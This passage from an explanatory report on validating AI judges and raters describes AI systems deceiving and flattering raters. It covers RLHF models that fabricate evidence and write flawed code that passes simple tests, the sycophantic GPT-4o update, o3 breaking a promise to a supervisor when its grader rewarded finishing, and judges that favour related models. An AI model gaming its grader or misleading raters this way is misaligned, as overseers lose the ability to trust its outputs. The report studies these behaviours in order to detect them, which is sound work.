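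Discussion can make two people agree without making either of them more accurate. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been in the same discussion. Agreement with the other pair was 53% for all original preferences and 68% for revised preferences held with strong confidence. Most of this gain came from counting only strong-confidence preferences, since agreement for all revised preferences was only 49%. Among strong-confidence preferences, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, but with only 76 and 65 comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

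The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher rated the proposals at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77% of the time. Leading models scored between 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, narrowly better than chance, and the other models' results were all consistent with guessing.

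The 77% is an estimate of human performance, and a model could score higher. If the benchmark's labels and the other researchers' scores are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87%, and Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. With only 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so a model that scores 41% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

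Some of the models' failures have specific causes. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which the researchers had been instructed not to focus on. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

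The quality of the labels is less clear. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* at LessWrong, a discussion website, doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also includes only pairs with a large score gap, so it doesn't test close calls, where a research team may most need help.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested results and found a very different picture. It gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two findings don't conflict, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals. But unlike Baig and colleagues,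 who had to rely on opinions, Jaffe and Sherburn could measure success directly.

### Estimating rater error without correct labels

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each rater is wrong when nobody knows the correct labels. It is the counterpart, for labels, of the three-source formula for home values. For pass-or-fail labels it works as follows:

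1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to calculate how often each rater passes good items and how often each passes bad ones.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each item is good, so that more accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

Suppose half the items are good, rater A is right 95% of the time, and raters B and C are each right 70% of the time, on good and bad items alike. If A passes an item and the other two fail it, a majority vote fails it. But a good item produces this pattern with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.6%, and a bad one with probability 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.5%. The item therefore has a 78% chance of being good, so A's rating outweighs the other two combined.

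The method can recover the three accuracies because the most accurate rater agrees with the others more often than they agree with each other. If errors are equally likely on good and bad items, there is a short formula. Let g be the share of items on which two raters agree:

(2 × A's accuracy − 1)² = (2g_AB − 1)(2g_AC − 1) / (2g_BC − 1)

In the example, A agrees with each of the others on 68% of the items, and the others agree with each other on 58%. The right-hand side is 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81, so A's accuracy is 95%.

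Now suppose B and C are two AI judges that both favour long answers. Each is still right 70% of the time, but they make most of their mistakes on the same items and agree with each other 90% of the time.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 95% |

The shared errors have reversed the ranking, and the method's answers now go against the best rater's. Something similar could happen with Mao's data, where the models agreed with each other far more than with either person. The method would tend to score the models as more accurate than the people, whether or not they were.

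Three raters who give pass-or-fail labels can produce eight patterns, so the data supply seven independent frequencies. The method has to estimate seven unknowns, namely two error rates for each rater and the share of good items, which leaves no data to test the assumption that the raters' errors are independent. A fourth rater raises the count to 15 frequencies and nine unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal that some raters share errors. Planting items with known answers also helps, such as a correct reply that the validator has altered to include a mistake. If B and C pass most of the long replies with planted mistakes and A doesn't, the validator knows which estimates to distrust.

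### When more than one rating is defensible

Dawid and Skene's method treats every disagreement as somebody's error, and so does the binary correction. Suppose 70% of replies have one defensible label, which raters always give, and for the other 30% both "good" and "bad" are defensible, so raters are evenly split. An AI judge that never gives an indefensible verdict will agree with a single rater 70% + 15% = 85% of the time. A perfect judge gets the same 85% when there is always one right answer and raters miss it 15% of the time, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether disagreements come from rater error or from replies with two defensible labels.

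Asking the same raters again a few weeks later can help separate careless mistakes from differences in values, since careless mistakes will often change and differences in values should mostly stay. After saving the original responses, the validator can also show each rater the other's label and reasons and ask whether that label is defensible.

Legitimate disagreement can be settled by rule. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges, creates reference sets for AI news answers. Two experts label each answer separately, using written standards. When they disagree because of what the company calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group of experts decides, by majority vote if necessary. The company requires a score of at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. Experts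 reached 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, but only 0.65 on which way it leaned.

These figures show how consistently experts apply the standards, not whether other people would accept the standards. One standard counts refusing to argue the side the user asked for as a failure of neutrality, which some people would dispute. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might have chosen different labels and that a single label hides real ambiguity. They plan to mark ambiguous cases in future.

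Another option is to state the standard in the question. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) uses the majority vote of experts as its main reference, but also has models compare the same two items under different stated conditions, such as the tastes of a particular period or social circle. For advice, raters could judge the same reply twice, once for a user who wants a plan and once for a user who wants comfort. This may remove much of the disagreement, because raters would no longer be imagining different users.

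In a study by Rajkomar and colleagues, an AI model sorted health questions by topic, purpose and other features. No agreed answers existed, so two physicians reviewed the labels for 80 questions. They judged only whether each label was reasonable, and accepted 97% of them. But the physicians saw the model's label before forming their own view, just as an appraiser sees the contract price before valuing a home, so they may have accepted labels they wouldn't have chosen. Adding some deliberately wrong labels would show how often reviewers accept labels they should reject.

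In a stricter version, raters mark every label they would accept before they see the AI judge's verdict. Suppose they do this for 100 replies, and both labels are acceptable for 30 of them. Judge A is right on all 70 clear replies but agrees with the minority of raters on all 30 contested ones. Judge B makes 5 mistakes on the clear replies and agrees with the majority on all 30 contested ones.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
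|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 70% | 95% |
| Verdicts that raters accept | 100% | 95% |

B looks far better when judged against majority labels, although only B gave verdicts that no rater could defend. A developer may still prefer B if the product should follow the majority's values. The validator should therefore report the judge's error rate on clear cases separately from which way it leans on contested ones.

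## Finding out whether an AI system is influencing its raters

Raters' labels are a fair test of an AI system only if the system has not helped to shape them. If it has, the labels are an endogenous reference, like a sale price that ended up closer to the Zestimate because the Zestimate was published. Developers may train a model on raters' approval, so that it learns what raters reward. The model's explanations may persuade raters to accept an answer they would otherwise have rejected. Raters who use AI every day may adopt its standards without noticing, and apply them even when they work without it.

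Suppose raters are right on 85% of items and a model copies all their labels, including the mistakes. It agrees with them 100% of the time but is right only 85% of the time. A second model that is right on 95% of items, with errors unrelated to the raters', agrees with them on 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%. A validator who chooses the model with the higher agreement would pick the first, which makes three times as many mistakes. Real models can't copy raters' careless slips on new items, because slips follow no pattern, but they can learn raters' habitual mistakes.

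### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), software learns to predict raters' judgments, and a language model then learns to produce answers that the software scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. They used tasks with known answers, which they hid from the raters. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

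| | Reading, trained on ratings of similar answers | Reading, trained on general chatbot ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

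The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the first column, raters ended up less accurate than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests raters usually tried. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

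These were small models by today's standards. There were also too few human ratings of programs to train on, so the reward for programming was passing the two simplest tests. This stand-in was realistic, since its correlation with raters' judgments (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

A similar failure reached the public a year later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. It did well in the company's automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

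The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also used in training. The company suspects that several changes together caused the problem, so the ratings may explain only part of it.

### Models that side with their grader

Training may teach a model something more general than a few tricks, namely to work out what its grader wants. While the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves just like one that follows the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They changed a model's beliefs about its grader, where a belief is simply a claim that the model acts on:

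1. Write thousands of articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, never what an AI does about it.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour.

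Each set describes a conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume the leadership shared it. The researchers trained the model instead of giving it a written instruction because a model may recognise such an instruction as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool but can't finish its work without it.

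| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled its odds of breaking a promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the effect of beliefs about the grader also grew for harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the conflict was between users and the leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the later versions were just better at absorbing documents.

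Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It correctly identified the first two, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attributed this to weak training. As a further check, they tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

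This is good evidence that one training run made o3 more sensitive to its grader. But the grader was software, the tasks were mostly short, and other training runs may differ. A small shift would also be hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers trained a model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. Reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader appeared in 27% of episodes. That rate may not apply to ordinary training, where tasks are harder to exploit.

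### Persuasive explanations

A model can persuade its raters without targeting them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy before and after discussing it in writing. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

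The AI's main advantage seems to have been that it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters'. Across the groups in the experiments, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, which predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's impression that the partner had lied or made things up.

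A long explanation could therefore raise a model's ratings without making its answers better. Raters may be harder to persuade than the people in these experiments, who were discussing politics and had no reward for spotting errors. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months, but this doesn't help a validator, because raters score answers straight away.

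*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to a rater's job, since the questions had right answers. Without feedback, the AI persuaded people in 81% of conversations when it argued for the true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Among people who received short hints instead of a conversation, feedback that let them learn the right answers reduced reliance on misleading hints from 29% to 4%, while reliance on helpful hints stayed at about 30%. Raters may therefore benefit from practising on items with known answers.

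### Raters who work with AI

Some developers show raters the model's suggested label and ask them to correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how this affects the model's score. Five people labelled the themes in each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The researchers compared GPT-4's labels with these majority labels using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added themes and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but it scored 0.47 when the raters had worked alone and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions.

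Measures of rater agreement don't detect this influence. The share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five people also chose rose from 8% without help to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. Conclusions about the conversations also changed. Raters working alone found only 4 cases of "basing decisions on data", making it the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated, while raters who saw suggestions found 19. Schroeder and colleagues had no correct answers to check against, so the raters who saw suggestions may have noticed themes that the others missed. Even if they did, comparing GPT-4 with labels it had suggested would not be a fair test.

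Raters also accept more mistakes when correcting them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion let more errors through. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more. A developer could require the same amount of work whether a rater accepts or rejects a suggestion, and include both AI enthusiasts and AI sceptics among the raters.

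AI help can still make raters more accurate, depending on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and the raters' majority vote 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When the researchers also showed the checker's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on the checker too much. The search results and quotations stopped helping as raters gained practice, so a validator has to repeat this kind of comparison.

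*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar risk in showing people an AI's answers. On questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

An AI system can keep influencing raters after it stops helping them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent, and choosing "sad" more often was an easy way to match more of them.

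A new group then worked with this model, giving their own answer on each trial before seeing the model's. Even so, the share of "sad" among their first answers rose from 49.9% to an average of 56.3%, and reached 61.4% in the last block. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people in a medical classification task kept repeating a biased AI's errors after its help had ended. Raters with clear definitions and more time might be influenced less than people guessing the emotion in faces.

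### AI judges that favour related models

An AI judge can favour models that resemble it even if nobody intended this. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges from the GPT and Claude families gave higher scores to other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but top models often score so close together that a small bias can change their ranking. For example, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was only 0.02, about the size of a judge's bias towards itself.

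Training data can carry the preference from one model to another. Developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote, and a model related to the older one may then judge the new model's output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that this bias averaged 8.9% on the paper's scale when the older model and the judge came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family. It averaged 19.3% when one had been trained on the other's text and both used the same instructions.

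Some studies find no clear bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of images and text, Qwen-based judges favoured each other in 9 of 12 pairings. If each pairing were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would do so 7% of the time. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference among judges of short answers taken from a passage, perhaps because the judges could check the answers against the text.

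A judge may also rate its relatives highly because they really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that uses tasks with verifiable answers to separate the two explanations. A validator without such tasks can compare judges from two families:

| | Score for model X | Score for model Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge related to X | 8.4 | 8.0 | +0.4 |
| Judge related to Y | 8.1 | 8.2 | −0.1 |

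If X is really better, both judges should favour it by about the same amount. Here their score differences are 0.5 points apart, which suggests that one or both judges have a family bias. The comparison can't show which judge is biased or detect a preference that both share.

Using a judge that took no part in training also helps. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to score well with a small Qwen judge learned to write overly long replies and repeat earlier lines. These habits were less effective at raising scores from Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't used in training. If the training judge's scores rise much faster than an outside judge's, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge's weaknesses.

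Another remedy is to train a critic to argue against the model's answers. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic was slow to learn how to convince an AI judge of the right verdict, even though it could learn to recognise correct solutions fairly well. The judge can therefore still be the weak point.

### Tests a validator can run

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
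|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known answers, hidden from raters | Wrong answers that raters accept | Influence on tasks of other kinds |
| Ratings with and without the model's explanation | Persuasion by the explanation | Persuasion by the answer itself, such as a confident tone |
| Judgments recorded before the rater sees the model's answer | Leaning towards that particular answer | Standards that raters have already absorbed |
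| Planted errors | Raters who trust the model too much or check too little | Kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant |
| Slower expert review of a random sample | Mistakes that hurried raters overlook | Mistakes and standards that the experts share with the raters |
| Later outcomes | Advice that pleased people at first and then failed | Advice with no visible result, and people who don't report back |

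When the correct answers are known, the most useful comparison is between two versions of the same model, such as before and after training on approval. The validator mixes the two versions' answers without labeling them and compares the share of each version's wrong answers that raters accept. If the true acceptance rates are 30% and 40%, the validator needs about 180 wrong answers from each version for the difference to be twice its standard error. A model that is wrong 40% of the time would have to answer 450 questions to produce that many.

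To test explanations, the validator randomly decides which raters see them. Including items with known answers shows whether the explanations inform or mislead. Suppose half the answers are right:

| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| All answers accepted | 60% | 75% |
| Raters' judgments that are correct | 70% | 65% |

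The explanations made the raters less accurate, but a validator without the known answers would see only the third row and might conclude that explanations make the model more useful.

If raters record a judgment before seeing the model's answer, the validator can count how often they change it after seeing a different one. In the faces experiment, people did so 33% of the time, compared with 4% when they could revise their answer without seeing anyone else's. Some changes correct real mistakes, so the validator should keep both labels but test the model against the first.

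Glickman and Sharot showed that even first judgments can drift. To check for this drift, the validator can split a batch of items at random and have raters label half before they start using the system and half six months later. If the later labels are closer to the model's, the raters may have absorbed its standards, though experience or clearer instructions could have the same effect. A second group that doesn't use the system during those months would help separate these causes.

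Planted errors should resemble the model's own mistakes, because a check that catches artificial errors may miss real ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but was not much better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. To make planted errors realistic, a validator can reuse mistakes that earlier versions of the system made.

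AI judges are a risky substitute for people in this test. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in texts and had two models revise them with or without feedback from users. The revisions made without feedback repaired fewer of the errors, but AI judges still preferred them when the larger model had written them.

As an example of expert review, suppose raters approve 80% of answers, while experts with no time limit approve 70% of 200 answers chosen at random from the same set. If the two groups disagree on about a fifth of the 200, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points. The company also has to act on the result, which OpenAI didn't do when its expert testers had doubts.

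A validator can ask people to rate advice immediately and again once they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with shopping advice. A customer scored −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. The score for buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 scored 0.8.

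Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied, but their average score for real benefit fell below zero, partly because the model claimed products had features they lacked. When the ratings came after the simulated purchase, both satisfaction and real benefit rose. Language models played the customers and raters in training, but Liang and colleagues also found better results and higher satisfaction in a study with real people.

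### Do results on checkable tasks carry over?

The tests that rely on known answers work for facts, code and mathematics, but developers most need raters for tasks such as advice, writing and research plans. A model might do well on checkable tasks only because its developers could correct its mistakes there, or because it recognises them as tests. Højmark and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, since a model may reason about graders when it writes code but try to please the user in conversation.

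A bad result on checkable tasks is more likely to hold for uncheckable ones than a good result is. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted most of the wrong answers about a passage they could consult, and they would probably do no better on advice with nothing to consult. A good result needs more support, and a validator can get some by making the checkable tasks look like the uncheckable ones. For example, raters could judge advice on old cases without learning how those cases ended, alongside new cases of similar length and subject.

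The validator can also group the checkable tasks by how long an expert needs to check them. Suppose the raters' approval rate exceeds the system's accuracy by 2 percentage points on tasks that take a minute to check, 6 points on those that take ten minutes and 13 points on those that take an hour. The validator should then expect a gap of more than 13 points on advice that nobody can check. If the gap stays at 2 points, the validator has more reason to trust the ratings on such advice, though this still assumes that the pattern continues.

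This reply doesn't work for qualities that depend on people's values, such as how blunt advice should be. These qualities have no correct answer to compare raters' approval with, so influence can only mean that raters' standards have moved towards the model's behaviour. The validator can compare today's labels with labels from before the system's release, which the system can't have influenced. But people's standards also change for other reasons, and earlier AI systems may have influenced the old labels.
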